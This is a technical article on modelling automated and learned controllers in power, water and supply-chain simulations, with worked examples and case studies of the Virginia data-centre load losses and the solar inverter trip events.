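# How to represent AI-driven controllers and automated decision agents in infrastructure simulations

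## Infrastructure simulations and the software that now makes decisions in them

An infrastructure simulation is a computer model that steps one or more systems (a power grid, a water network, roads, a supply chain) through time to see how disturbances develop and spread. Planners and engineers rely on these models because a failure in one system often causes damage in another, and because they cannot cut off a city's electricity to see what would stop working. Known physical laws govern the pipes, wires and tanks in the model, but not the decisions about how to operate the system. In real infrastructure, software now makes or influences a growing share of those decisions, such as which generator runs, which valve closes and how much stock a warehouse orders. A simulation that models these decisions incorrectly can give wrong results even if its physics is correct.

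### What the simulation computes

In an invented town, one substation powers the pumps that fill a water tank of 600 cubic metres. The town draws 100 cubic metres an hour, of which 40 go to a factory that needs cooling water. The factory gets its electricity from elsewhere. At noon a fault cuts off the substation.

The simulation keeps a list of quantities, the state: whether the substation is live, how much water the tank holds, whether the factory is running. At every time step it works out the next state from the present one. For the tank the calculation is

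water at the next step = water now + (inflow − outflow) × length of the step

With the pumps out, no water flows into the tank, so it falls to 500 cubic metres at one o'clock and 400 at two, and runs dry at six, when the factory stops. If a repair crew restores the substation at four, 200 cubic metres remain and the factory keeps running.

The result changes if the water company has software that shuts the factory's valve once the tank is down to half, to keep water for homes and fire hydrants. The tank reaches 300 at three o'clock, so the factory stops an hour before the crew finishes. The fault and the repair are the same as before, but the simulation now shows a shutdown where it previously showed none.

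### Three common forms

Stock-and-flow models, also called system dynamics models, describe a system as a few accumulated quantities, such as the water in the tank above or the money in a maintenance budget, and the rates that fill or drain them. *Resilient Infrastructure Network Scheduling* (Murali, 2024) modelled the money for water pipes and roads in Tampa, Florida, as stocks, with repair spending moving components from poor to good condition. In the simulations, the best split of funds between water and roads was 27 to 73 when 5% of components had failed and 23 to 77 when 10% had. Stock-and-flow models run fast and suit questions about totals over weeks or months. However, they cannot show which pipe burst, and they represent a decision only as a formula that sets a rate.

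Agent-based models represent a system's parts individually, and the larger pattern emerges from their interactions. An agent is any decision-maker in the simulation, whether a person, a firm or a piece of software. Murali's model has repair crews that travel by the shortest route, along with 197 pipe segments and 249 road segments. The segments can fail at random or under set conditions, and a failure can spread to whatever lies in the same place. Murali also counts the segments as agents, as is common in this kind of modelling, although they make no decisions. Modelling in this much detail requires someone to supply a rule of behaviour for every agent.

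Linked simulators keep a separate program for each sector and pass values between them at set moments. In the invented town, a grid simulator would send the substation's voltage to a water simulator, which would send back the load of the pumps. Voltage changes in thousandths of a second and a tank's water level over hours, so the modeller has to choose how often the programs exchange values. An action that starts and ends between two exchanges never reaches the other sector. A single tool can also span sectors and timescales. The control-room simulator in *Control Room of the Future*, from NREL (the US laboratory now named the National Laboratory of the Rockies), covers the whole western North American grid and its dependence on natural gas, from steady operation to fast transients.

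Modellers mix the forms freely. In the Tampa model, budget stocks limit how many repairs crews can make in a day, and finished repairs feed back into the stocks.

### Policies, closed loops and learned controllers

A policy is the rule, written or learned, that turns what an agent observes into what it does. "Shut the factory's valve when the tank is down to half" is a written policy, and anyone who reads it can predict what the agent will do at any tank level.

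The valve software also works in a closed loop: its actions change the state that it and others observe next. With the factory cut off, the town draws 60 cubic metres an hour, so at four o'clock the tank holds 240 instead of 200. The idle factory also draws less electricity from the grid. A modeller who replays a recording of past valve decisions loses these effects, because the recorded actions cannot respond to a tank level that differs from the one on the day of the recording.

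A learned controller is a controller whose policy came from training on data or in simulation, with nobody writing it by hand. Engineers can fit one to records of what human operators did. They can also use reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error against a numerical reward. Du, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *Role of Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Based Robust Control of Cyber-Physical Energy Systems*, treat the automatic control of energy, water and transport systems as a chain of decisions under uncertainty, which is the kind of problem RL addresses. They work through an example with Q-learning, one of its simplest methods. The program keeps a score Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, an estimate of all the reward that will follow. After each trial it corrects the score:

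Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The number α sets the size of the correction, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Once training ends, the policy is to take the action with the highest score.

Real systems have too many states for a table, so a neural network usually estimates the scores. Murali trained one such network for pipes and another for roads. The state is the list of failed components, the action is an order of repair, and the reward is the sum of the components' sizes, each weighted by its place in the order. With 5% of both networks broken, the learned schedule restored everything in 30 days, compared with 36 days when crews repaired failures in the order they occurred. The result comes from a simulator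 and was reported in a short conference paper, so it is weak evidence about Tampa. It does show how much the decision rule alone can change a simulation's main result.

Unlike a controller, a forecasting model turns observations into a prediction that another agent acts on. A simulation still has to include the model if its mistakes would change what that agent does.

### What conventional simulations assume about decisions

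Most simulations fill the place of the decision-maker with one of three stand-ins.

Fixed rules, such as repairing failures in the order they occur, are the simplest way to represent decisions. They suit a relay or a thermostat because the model can use the same rule as the device. A learned controller with frozen settings is, strictly speaking, also a fixed rule, but it is spread over thousands or millions of numbers that no engineer can read off and copy into a model. A modeller can fit a simple rule to the controller's ordinary behaviour, but the fit is not guaranteed to hold outside the conditions it was based on. The controller's settings may also change. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries, covers AI in the computers that run physical equipment and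 lists as one risk that models of the physical process drift over time.

Power and market models commonly assume perfect optimisation, in which the simulated operator always finds the cheapest safe arrangement. A learned controller imperfectly maximises its training reward, which may leave out things the modeller cares about. Murali's reward, for example, measures the size of a component and has no term for a hospital that the pipe supplies. Even software that does optimise can go wrong when its inputs are faulty. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) traces most pricing anomalies in the Texas grid operator's real-time market to faulty data entering the program that dispatches generators, and adds that some errors could go undetected for more than six months. A simulation that assumes every dispatch is optimal cannot represent these errors.

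The third stand-in is a person who notices the problem, has time to think and does the right thing, which was always an optimistic assumption. According to slides by Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, even regular weather can set off a great many alarms in a control room. Learned software makes the assumption less realistic, since the person may be checking a recommendation without seeing its basis, or may learn of an action only after it has happened. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that one expert told Utility Dive that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why".

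### Three difficulties

**Unknown behaviour in unusual conditions.** Suppose the water company replaces its half-tank rule with an RL policy that observes the tank level and whether the pumps have power. In training, the policy loses one point for each hour the factory is idle and twenty for each hour the homes are dry, and outages last between one and four hours. The tank holds six hours of water, so it never empties in training, and the best policy is to leave the factory's valve open throughout. That policy beats the half-tank rule in every training case in which the rule would have acted. Now suppose an outage lasts ten hours. By five o'clock the tank is down to 100 cubic metres, lower than in any training run, and training has not determined what the policy does next. The homes run dry at six if it leaves the valve open, and at 6:40 if it shuts the valve at once. Under the half-tank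 rule they would have had water until eight. This matters because infrastructure simulations exist largely to study severe outages like this one.

**Controllers that act alike can fail together.** A bad control policy in one town is a local problem, but if forty towns bought the same product, their water tanks can all empty on the same evening, and the tanker lorries that could have helped one town cannot help them all. Reacting to the same voltage or price can be enough to make controllers act together, even if they are neither identical nor learned. Data centres have disconnected from the grid together when the voltage dipped, and in supply chains small changes in demand grow into large swings in orders. A simulation that draws each controller's mistakes independently will average them out and so understate the risk of simultaneous failure.

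The final collapse in the Iberian blackout of April 2025 took seconds. No operator can act that fast, so the outcome depends on the automatic devices, and a simulation in which a human steps in to correct them makes the system look safer than it is.

### Where deployment stands in late 2026

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper of 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. They expect AI to gradually displace human labour and leave fewer chances to intervene in real time. Grid operators and regulators give narrower accounts, and the difference matters for what goes into a model.

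A modeller cannot tell from the label "AI" whether a controller is learned or follows rules that people wrote. Kroposki notes that energy companies have used AI for decades, and the list begins with expert systems, which follow written rules. Much of the fastest-acting equipment in a grid today, such as protective relays that disconnect a faulty line, is ordinary automation that also follows written rules.

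Learned software already in service mostly forecasts, inspects and advises. By August 2025 ERCOT was running two learned tools that forecast the charge held in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, from two hours to a week ahead. Each tool averages the output of several models and uses a separate neural network for some extreme weather, which suggests that ERCOT does not expect one model to work in all conditions. Wilden reports that utilities use AI to set maintenance priorities and forecast demand, and that uneven or unauditable outputs limit wider use. Verdantix's *AI In Grid Operations* likewise finds that adoption is growing in forecasting and planning but limited in real-time autonomous control. There is less public evidence outside electricity, though HSToday's column *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* describes transport networks that rely on AI to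 route traffic.

Learned control of the grid itself is still mostly in development or planned. ERCOT lists RL only among possible techniques for future applications, and attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what the models do. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026), and NREL is developing a virtual assistant for control rooms. In Europe, ETIP SNET, an energy-networks platform, has proposed pilots through 2027 and full implementation from 2030, according to EM-Power's *Optimizing Grid Operation*. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators, wants mechanisms to guarantee that AI supports control-room staff without displacing their oversight.

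Regulators are still finding out which AI systems utilities use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an audit of AI at gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). The utilities must file twice a year and state whether each system is classical machine learning or generative AI, with the first filings due in 60 days (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). The known uses in New York are inspections, outage management and customer service.

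For a power grid in late 2026, a reasonable starting point is to model fast actions as automation that follows written rules, include learned forecasts that feed human and market decisions, and add learned controllers in scenarios for later years. This could be wrong for a particular grid. ERCOT's account is more than a year old, and the New York order applies to utilities but not to the companies that trade power, own batteries or run data centres, whose software also acts on the grid.

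## Listing the automated decisions a simulation has to include

Building the simulation starts with an inventory of automated decisions, because a modeller has to know that a controller exists before choosing how to represent it. Each entry covers one decision, so one machine may need several entries. A grid battery needs two, because the inverter that connects it to the grid reacts to voltage within milliseconds, while a trading program, often from another company, decides when to charge and discharge.

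### What to record

The inventory lists what each controller observes, what it can change, how fast it acts, how much load, flow or money it controls, who supplies it, and what it does when its inputs fail. The valve software in the invented town observes the tank level and can shut the factory's valve within a minute, stopping a flow of 40 cubic metres an hour. Its vendor may have sold the same product to other towns. If the level sensor breaks, the software might leave the valve as it is, so the factory would keep drawing water while the tank's level was unknown. This fallback makes little difference on an ordinary day but can determine the outcome of a long outage.

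Two entries are easy to get wrong. The amount a controller commands is the largest change it can cause, which may exceed the equipment's rating. For example, a 50-megawatt (MW) battery that switches from full charging to full discharging shifts the grid's balance by 100 MW. The speed entry should give the time from the event to the effect, including any deliberate delay.

For data centres, planners can use the questions in *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards. Among other things, NERC asks for the facility's highest and lowest demand by season, the split of demand between computers and cooling, how fast demand can rise and fall, the settings that disconnect the facility, and the voltage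 and delay at which it reconnects. It also asks for updates when the facility changes.

The table below lists the decisions from fastest to slowest. The figures for line protection and uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which keep computers running when the grid supply falters, come from NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* and NERC's draft *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026). The rest are typical orders of magnitude, and a modeller should replace them with values for the actual equipment.

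| Decision | Observes | Can change | Acts within | Commands | Supplier | If its inputs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line protection and reclosing | Current and voltage at the end of a line | Opens the line, then tries to reconnect it | 40–70 ms to open; up to a minute or more to reclose | One line, often hundreds of MW | Relay maker; the utility chooses the settings | Trips or stays idle, depending on the settings |
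| Data-centre UPS | Voltage of the incoming supply | Moves computers to backup power and back | Milliseconds | 2–5 MW per central unit, 3–4 kW per rack unit | UPS maker; the owner may add logic | Usually moves to backup |
| Inverter control (solar, wind, batteries) | Voltage and frequency at its connection | Power output, disconnection | Milliseconds to seconds | Kilowatts to hundreds of MW | Inverter maker | Usually stops output |
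| Water pump and valve control | Tank levels, pressure | Pumps, valves | Seconds to minutes | A town's supply | Control-system vendor | Often holds the last position |
| Power trading | Prices, forecasts, battery charge | Bids, charging schedules | Seconds to an hour | MW and money | Trading firm or vendor | Keeps old bids or withdraws them |
| Generator dispatch | Demand, line flows, generator status | Output targets | About five minutes | A region's generation | Grid operator and its vendor | Reuses the last good data; an operator may step in |
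| Traffic routing | Travel times | Drivers' routes | Minutes | Thousands of vehicles | Navigation company | Uses typical travel times |
| Stock replenishment | Stock, sales, forecasts | Orders to suppliers | Hours to days | The value of the orders | Retailer or vendor | Repeats a usual order or waits for a planner |

### What an omission cost in Virginia

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Over the next 82 seconds, demand fell by about 1,500 MW, which the grid's operators had not anticipated. According to NERC, all of the lost demand was from data centres, and utility equipment did not disconnect any of it.

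The failed arrester left a permanent short circuit. Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so utilities set relays to reconnect a line soon after opening it. On this line, the relays at each end tried three times. Both ends reconnected together on the first attempt and separately on the other two, which produced five more short circuits. The protection cleared every short circuit correctly, but each time the voltage in the area dropped to between 0.25 and 0.40 of normal.

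| Dip | Cause | Seconds after the first | Length | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrester fails | 0 | 42 ms | 1 |
| 2 | Both ends reconnect | 0.5 | 66 ms | 2 |
| 3 | End A reconnects | 15.9 | 58 ms | 3 |
| 4 | End B reconnects | 21.3 | 50 ms | 4 |
| 5 | End A reconnects | 76.2 | 66 ms | 2 |
| 6 | End B reconnects | 81.7 | 59 ms | 2 |

At each voltage dip, the UPS units took over powering the computers. A battery UPS normally returns its load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, so the grid loses the demand only briefly. A rotary UPS, which uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, typically stays on its own power until someone switches it back by hand.

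Some data centres also had logic that counts dips. Typically, after three dips within one minute, the building switches to backup power and stays there until a person reconnects it. This is a sensible precaution for one building, since repeated dips may mean that the supply is about to fail. The third dip came 15.9 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 MW of load left the grid, and it did not return for hours.

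The drop in demand raised the grid's frequency from 60 to 60.047 hertz and its voltage to 1.07 times normal. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off capacitor banks, which raise it. The event did no serious harm. The lost load was spread across about 60 separate load points of 2 to 85 MW each, at 25 to 30 substations, according to Bauer (2025) in *Data Center Event*.

### Why planning models did not show it

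Most utilities simulate demand with the composite load model, a standard mix of motors, electronics and simpler loads. As the voltage falls from an upper threshold to a lower one, the electronic load disconnects in proportion to the drop. When the voltage recovers, a preset fraction reconnects at once. WECC (2025), the reliability organisation for the western grid, suggested interim values for data centres, with thresholds of 0.85 and 0.50 of normal voltage and a reconnecting fraction of 85%. With these thresholds, half the electronic load is off when the voltage has fallen to 0.675 of normal.

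In a simulation of the July 2024 dips with these settings, all 1,500 MW of electronic load disconnects at the first dip because the voltage falls below 0.50. About 40 milliseconds later, 1,275 MW reconnects and 225 MW stays off. The other five dips cause no further lasting loss because the model tracks the lowest voltage so far, not the number of dips. The lasting loss is therefore 225 MW in the simulation, compared with at least 1,260 MW on the real grid.

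If a planner set the returning fraction to zero, the simulation would give the right total loss for this fault, but all of it would occur at the first dip. It would also give the same loss after any single deep dip, which would be wrong for dips after which a battery UPS would have returned its load.

According to NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026), the model's simple electronic part was adequate when electronic load meant mostly home computers and televisions. That part has no time delays for disconnection or reconnection, and NERC warns that using it for data centres gives "optimistic results" that hide risks. A newer model, PERC1, represents delays and staged reconnection but needs settings for each site. These settings have been difficult to obtain because NERC's standards did not require data-centre owners to submit models,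 and some owners regard the information as sensitive.

The counting rule is easy to simulate. The program stores the time of each dip, and when three fall within 60 seconds it sets the building's demand to zero until a simulated person reconnects it. Planners had not included the rule because they did not know about it. NERC's investigators learned of it by talking to the data-centre owners after the event.

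A simulation that included both the counters and the line's reclosing relays could also have tested a remedy. If the relays had waited more than a minute between rounds of reconnection, no building would have counted more than two dips in any minute.

### The larger event of July 2026

At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled loose on another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, and about 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup power. According to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), this was the largest such transfer that PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the surrounding region, had experienced. Early accounts gave lower figures, such as "roughly 3,000 MW" in *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026). Grid frequency rose to 60.092 hertz, about twice the deviation of 2024, and the customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

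Again, one fault was followed by a series of failed reconnections. According to the log of Dominion, the local utility, the line reconnected immediately and then 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after it first opened, almost exactly the 2024 schedule. The log shows 2,970 MW leaving 24 seconds after the line opened. Dip counting would explain a loss at about that time, but the log puts it eight seconds after the third dip, and neither PJM nor Dominion named counting as the cause in their August findings. Wharton attributes the transfer more generally to poor ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance.

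The sudden loss of demand then pushed the voltage up, and according to PJM the high voltage led a further 1,099 MW of data centres to disconnect. NERC's account of 2024 includes no such sequence. This is a closed loop, because the protection in some buildings changed the voltage that the protection in other buildings then measured. To reproduce it, a simulation needs the protection settings for high voltage as well as low voltage, and the automatic switches that began to disconnect the capacitor banks as the voltage rose.

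Anyone fitting a model to this event should treat the timing as provisional. The later loss is at 07:57:40 in Dominion's log, but PJM's load figures show a fall of almost 3,800 MW by 07:56:45. The two losses in the log total 4,069 MW, while Dominion measured a net fall of 3,869 MW in its own area.

### Ordinary automation, same lesson

As far as the investigations show, no learned controller caused either event. Some of the data centres may have been running AI, but protective devices disconnected them, and the one rule that investigators have identified is simple enough to state in a sentence. ESIG, an association of power-system specialists, compares the problem to the North American blackout of 2003, when generators' protection settings, each reasonable on its own, together took a great deal of generation offline.

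The lesson still applies to learned controllers because the simulations went wrong before anyone had to model a complicated policy. If the inventory omits a decision, the results will not include its effects, whether a counter or a neural network makes it. A missing decision is also likely to be harder to find when the controller is learned. NERC could get the counting rule by asking the owners, but the owner of a learned controller may know what reward it was trained on and still not know when it would disconnect.

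The counters also show that a single test of a controller can mislead. An engineer who subjected a building to one dip would have seen it return to the grid and might have recorded it as harmless. A learned controller that takes recent history as an input can also respond differently when an event is repeated, so the "observes" column should include how far back that history goes.

### Deciding what to leave out

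A full inventory for a region could run to many thousands of entries, and most of them will not affect the result. To find the ones that can go, the modeller first settles on a quantity D, the smallest disturbance that would change the answer to the question the simulation is meant to settle. The next step is to group controllers that follow the same rule and could react to the same event. The size of a group is

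S = N × P

where N is the number of copies and P is the largest change one copy can cause. Starting with the smallest groups, the modeller can drop entries until their combined size reaches a tenth of D. The limit applies to the total because many small omissions can add up to a large one. The tenth is a judgement, and a modeller who doubts it can restore the largest omitted groups and see whether the answer moves.

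The list should group controllers by the rule they follow as well as by manufacturer. NERC found many variations among the UPS controls in Virginia, so a list sorted by vendor might have split the buildings into groups that looked small. Where the settings are unknown, it is safer to count all controllers of that kind as copies. P should also include any effects the action triggers elsewhere. The reclosing relays in 2024 controlled a single line, but the voltage dips they caused removed 1,500 MW of load.

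For the groups that remain, speed determines how they enter the model:

- If the effect is over within one time step, the modeller can usually leave the decision out.
- If the action takes less than a step but its effect lasts, the simulation should apply the result at the next step.
- If the controller cannot react before the simulated period ends, the schedule it has already set stays in the model and its decision rule does not.

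A large effect that ends within one time step needs one more check, because other controllers may react to it during that step. Each of the six voltage dips in Virginia lasted less than a tenth of a second, so a simulation with one-second steps would have missed them all.

Suppose a study simulates the first three minutes after a line fault, in five-millisecond steps, to test whether the grid could suddenly lose 1,000 MW of demand. D is then 1,000 MW, and the omitted groups together must stay below 100 MW.

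**A dip counter in a data centre** stays on the list because of the combined size of the loads. The 60 load points of July 2024 averaged 25 MW and the largest was 85 MW, so each is below the limit on its own, but together they total 1,500 MW. The counter acts within tens of milliseconds and its effect lasts for hours, so the simulation has to include the dips, the count and the lasting loss of load.

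**A program that trades for batteries.** One company's software runs five 50 MW batteries. Each can swing by 100 MW, from full charging to full discharging, so the group's size is 500 MW, well over the limit. But the program commits its schedules an hour ahead, so nothing it decides after the fault can take effect within three minutes. The model therefore needs the batteries' existing schedules but not the trading policy. The inverters are listed separately and stay in the model because they react within milliseconds. A study of a whole day's trading would have to include the policy.

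A program that runs a town's water pumps controls a load of about 20 kW. Even if forty towns use the same program, their pumps draw only 0.8 MW in total, so a grid study can leave it out. A simulation of one town's water has to include the program, because it controls the whole inflow of 100 cubic metres an hour, enough to fill the tank in six hours. A linked simulation of power and water has to include it too, even though removing it would make no visible difference to the grid.

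## Choosing how to represent each controller

Once a controller is on the inventory, the modeller has to choose its representation, the form in which it appears in the simulation. Close copies need more access and usually more computing time. The aim is the least demanding form that still reproduces any behaviour that could change the study's answer, so one controller may need different forms in different studies.

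### The available forms

| Representation | Access it needs | Cost to run | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | The rule, from a manual, a settings file or the owner | Almost none | Exact behaviour, if the device follows that rule | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Optimiser | The controller's goal and limits | Milliseconds to minutes per decision | Sensible responses to new conditions | Mistakes, habits and bad forecasts |
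| Approximation fitted to logs | Records of inputs and actions | Almost none | Typical behaviour in the logged conditions | Rare conditions, and inputs missing from the logs |
| Frozen policy | The policy file and the code that prepares its inputs | Often under a millisecond per decision | The controller's actual responses, including odd ones | Later updates, and overrides outside the file |
| Supplier's sealed module | A licence and the settings in use on site | Often high, because it may need very short time steps | Detail that the supplier will not disclose | Any view of why it acted |
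| Language model called live | Paid access or a downloadable model, with the exact prompt and tools | Seconds and money per decision | Responses to text, and variation between runs | Repeatability, if the supplier changes the model |
| Gain, delay and limit | Totals for a whole population of controllers | Almost none | Size and timing of the average response | Individual controllers and sudden switches |

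A hand-written rule is the best choice when the device itself follows one, as the dip counters in Virginia do.

To represent a controller as an optimiser, the modeller sets a goal, such as maximising revenue, and a solver finds the best action within the limits at each step. This method can handle conditions that have never occurred because it works out each action afresh, but it does not reproduce the controller's poor decisions.

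Fitting an approximation means choosing a simple formula or a small network that reproduces the logged actions. Its main weakness is that it can be wrong in conditions the logs don't cover. In the invented town, if the learned valve policy's logs cover only outages like those in its training, the fitted rule is "leave the valve open", which matches every logged hour but is a guess once the tank is below 200 cubic metres. Missing inputs cause a different error. If the software also reads a weather forecast and shuts the valve early before hot days, but the logs omit the forecast, the valve appears to close at many different tank levels. The fitted rule then closes it at an average level that the software never uses.

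Matching the controller's logged actions is also too weak a test of an approximation. Each wrong action changes the next state the approximation receives, so the modeller has to run it in a closed loop and compare whole trajectories.

A frozen policy avoids the fitting problem because the simulation runs the trained network itself, but it must also scale the inputs as they were scaled in training. If the valve policy learned from tank levels written as fractions between 0 and 1, and the simulation passes it 300 instead of 0.5, the policy will return a valid-looking action with no error message. The simulation should also include any written safety checks that operators put around the policy. If the real controller keeps learning in service, a frozen copy goes out of date, and the modeller may have to let the copy learn during the run, which the next section covers.

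A sealed module is the supplier's program, compiled so that the modeller can pass it inputs and collect outputs but cannot see the code. Power engineers have used such modules for years, and their experience is the best available evidence of what can go wrong.

Calling a language model live makes sense when the real controller is a language model, such as an agent that reads suppliers' emails before it places an order. The cost grows quickly with the size of the study. With 100 agents, one decision a day, a simulated year and 200 repeated runs, a study needs 7.3 million calls. At an assumed two seconds and one cent each, that is $73,000 and about four hours with 1,000 calls running at once. A formula would avoid these calls, but it may behave differently from the model, as a simple scoring rule did in the freight study described in the section on shared signals.

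In a stock-and-flow model, a whole population of controllers becomes one equation with three settings:

response(t) = G × [p₀ − p(t − d)], held between −L and +L

For example, 10,000 home batteries of 5 kW each might charge when electricity is cheap. The price is p, its usual level is p₀, the delay d is ten minutes, and the batteries' combined limit L is 50 MW. The gain G is 2 MW for each dollar the price falls below p₀. If the price falls $15 below p₀, the batteries draw 30 MW ten minutes later. If it falls $40 below p₀, the formula gives 80 MW, but the limit caps the draw at 50 MW.

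The smooth slope exists only because different batteries start charging at different prices. If one supplier sets them all to start at $20 below the usual price, none of them charge at $19 below, but the formula gives 38 MW. At $20 below, all 50 MW of charging starts at once. A modeller can simplify further by reducing a controller to one number, its gap sensitivity, which the section on shared errors explains.

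### The same policy with a different interface

Even an exact copy of a policy gives wrong results if the simulation connects it to the world incorrectly. Under the town's half-tank rule, with an instant level reading, the valve shuts at three o'clock and the homes have water until eight, as before. If the reading arrives an hour late, the valve shuts at four with 200 cubic metres left, and the homes run dry at 7:20. Noise has a smaller effect here, since a sensor that reads 30 cubic metres too high delays the shutdown by 18 minutes.

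Simulations tend to supply better observations than a real controller would get. The easiest approach is to pass the true tank level to the policy at every step, but a real controller relies on a meter that reports every few minutes and sometimes fails. A power cut may disable the meter along with the pumps, so the simulation should be able to pass a missing or stale value. The modeller also has to check that the simulation can supply every input the policy needs. If the policy uses a forecast of tomorrow's demand, someone has to generate one with realistic errors, because passing the demand that the simulation will actually produce gives the policy information a real controller would not have.

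Limits on action matter in the same way. A battery that stores 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) can deliver 50 MW for two hours. If its policy commands three hours and the simulation does not track the charge, the simulated grid receives 50 MWh that the battery never stored. Some learned policies routinely issue commands beyond the equipment's limits because the training environment always trimmed those commands. Leaving out the trimming changes the policy's behaviour, so the inventory should record which component enforces each limit.

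Whether a study needs to account for supplier updates depends on the length of the simulated period. A study of the three minutes after a fault can ignore them, but over a simulated year, a supplier that retrains its product every month will have replaced the frozen copy eleven or twelve times. The modeller cannot simulate future versions, but can run the last few and check whether the results depend on which one is in service. If they do, the study should report a range.

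### What went wrong with models of inverters

Manufacturers write the software in the inverters that connect solar plants, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid, and plant owners depend on the manufacturers for models of that software.

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut Fire in California's Cajon Pass caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt line. Protection cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, as designed, without disconnecting any solar plant, yet 1,178 MW of solar generation stopped. According to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), about 700 MW of that came from inverters that calculated a frequency below 57 hertz from a voltage wave distorted by the fault, and tripped within 10 milliseconds. The real frequency never went below 59.867 hertz. Many manufacturers believed that the reliability standard required an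 instant trip at 57 hertz, though it only permitted one.

Another 450 MW or so was lost to momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while the voltage is more than 10% above or below normal. Output took about two minutes to recover.

The frequency error is a failure of the interface. Even if a modeller had copied the trip rule exactly, with the right threshold and delay, the simulated inverters would have stayed on, because planning studies normally use phasor models. These models track the size and timing of the voltage wave but assume that its shape is a clean sine curve, so the simulation contains no distorted wave to cause the frequency error.

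California's grid engineers then found that the Blue Cut event was one of eleven similar losses between August 2016 and May 2017. Manufacturers recommended adding a short delay before the frequency trip, but inverters kept dropping out for other reasons and in other places. On 9 May 2021, a fault near Odessa, Texas, which protection again cleared normally, caused solar plants up to 200 miles away to lose more than 1,100 MW (NERC 2021). In June 2022, 14 solar sites lost 1,709 MW in a second Odessa event, not counting plants that recovered within a second. Most of the known failures had not been corrected in the year between the two events, and nine of the 14 sites had also lost output in 2021, according to slides from ERCOT (2022).

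Between 2016 and 2024, ten such disturbances removed nearly 15,000 MW in total. Planning studies had predicted none of them. NERC could not reproduce the plants' behavior in its own studies afterwards, according to its *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025).

Part of the explanation is that models and plants had different settings. NERC (2025) compared the settings that owners reported for 150 plants with those in the model that planners use for the whole interconnected grid. The two agreed for 87% of plants on whether the plant responds to frequency, but for only 35% on the deadband, which is the deviation in frequency that a plant ignores before it raises its output. They agreed on the strength of the response for 46% of plants when frequency is low and 30% when it is high. Many owners needed the manufacturer or a consultant to fill in the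 form, and some of the reported field values may be wrong.

A mismatch like this can matter. Suppose the model of a 100 MW solar plant has a deadband of 0.036 hertz and a 5% droop, meaning that a frequency change of 5%, or 3 hertz, would move the plant through its full output. At 60.092 hertz, the peak in Virginia in July 2026, the simulated plant lowers its output by

(0.092 − 0.036) ÷ 3 × 100 MW ≈ 1.9 MW

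If the real deadband is 0.1 hertz, the plant does not respond. Across 10,000 MW of such plants, the simulation overstates support to the grid by almost 190 MW.

Sealed modules can still be useful. NERC recommends equipment-specific models for detailed local studies, though it regards standard library models as sufficient for the grid-wide base case. According to its 2025 alert, a supplier's model should come with a report comparing the model with measurements of the actual product, a table that maps each model setting to a setting on the device, and a log of firmware changes. The log is included because a firmware update can unintentionally reset a plant's controls to the factory defaults. A modeller who receives a sealed trading or pumping module can ask for the same documents.

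NERC's alert was voluntary, but binding rules have followed. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid, had approved ride-through standards for inverters by July 2025 and approved standards for sharing and validating models on 19 February 2026, according to Texas RE's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901*. PolicyRisk's *FERC Approves Solar-Wind Modeling Rules to Prevent Blackouts* reports that planners must now compare their system models with real events at least every 24 months. Standards for the planning studies are still being developed. The ride-through rule allows exemptions for some older plants, according to FERC's text in the Federal Register, so a simulation should not assume that every inverter meets it.

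Results are mixed so far. ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026) report that the 2025 inverter events in Texas all stayed below 500 MW, but that some plant controllers still measured frequency wrongly during faults. CAISO, NERC, and WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025) found that widespread losses of inverter output remained a notable risk in the western grid in late 2025.

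### Detail and practicality in data-centre models

Planners now face the same choice for data centres. The main alternative to a phasor model is an electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation, which calculates the voltage wave itself, including any distortions. It typically uses steps of about 50 microseconds, so three simulated minutes take 3.6 million steps, compared with 36,000 with five-millisecond steps. Each step also involves more equations.

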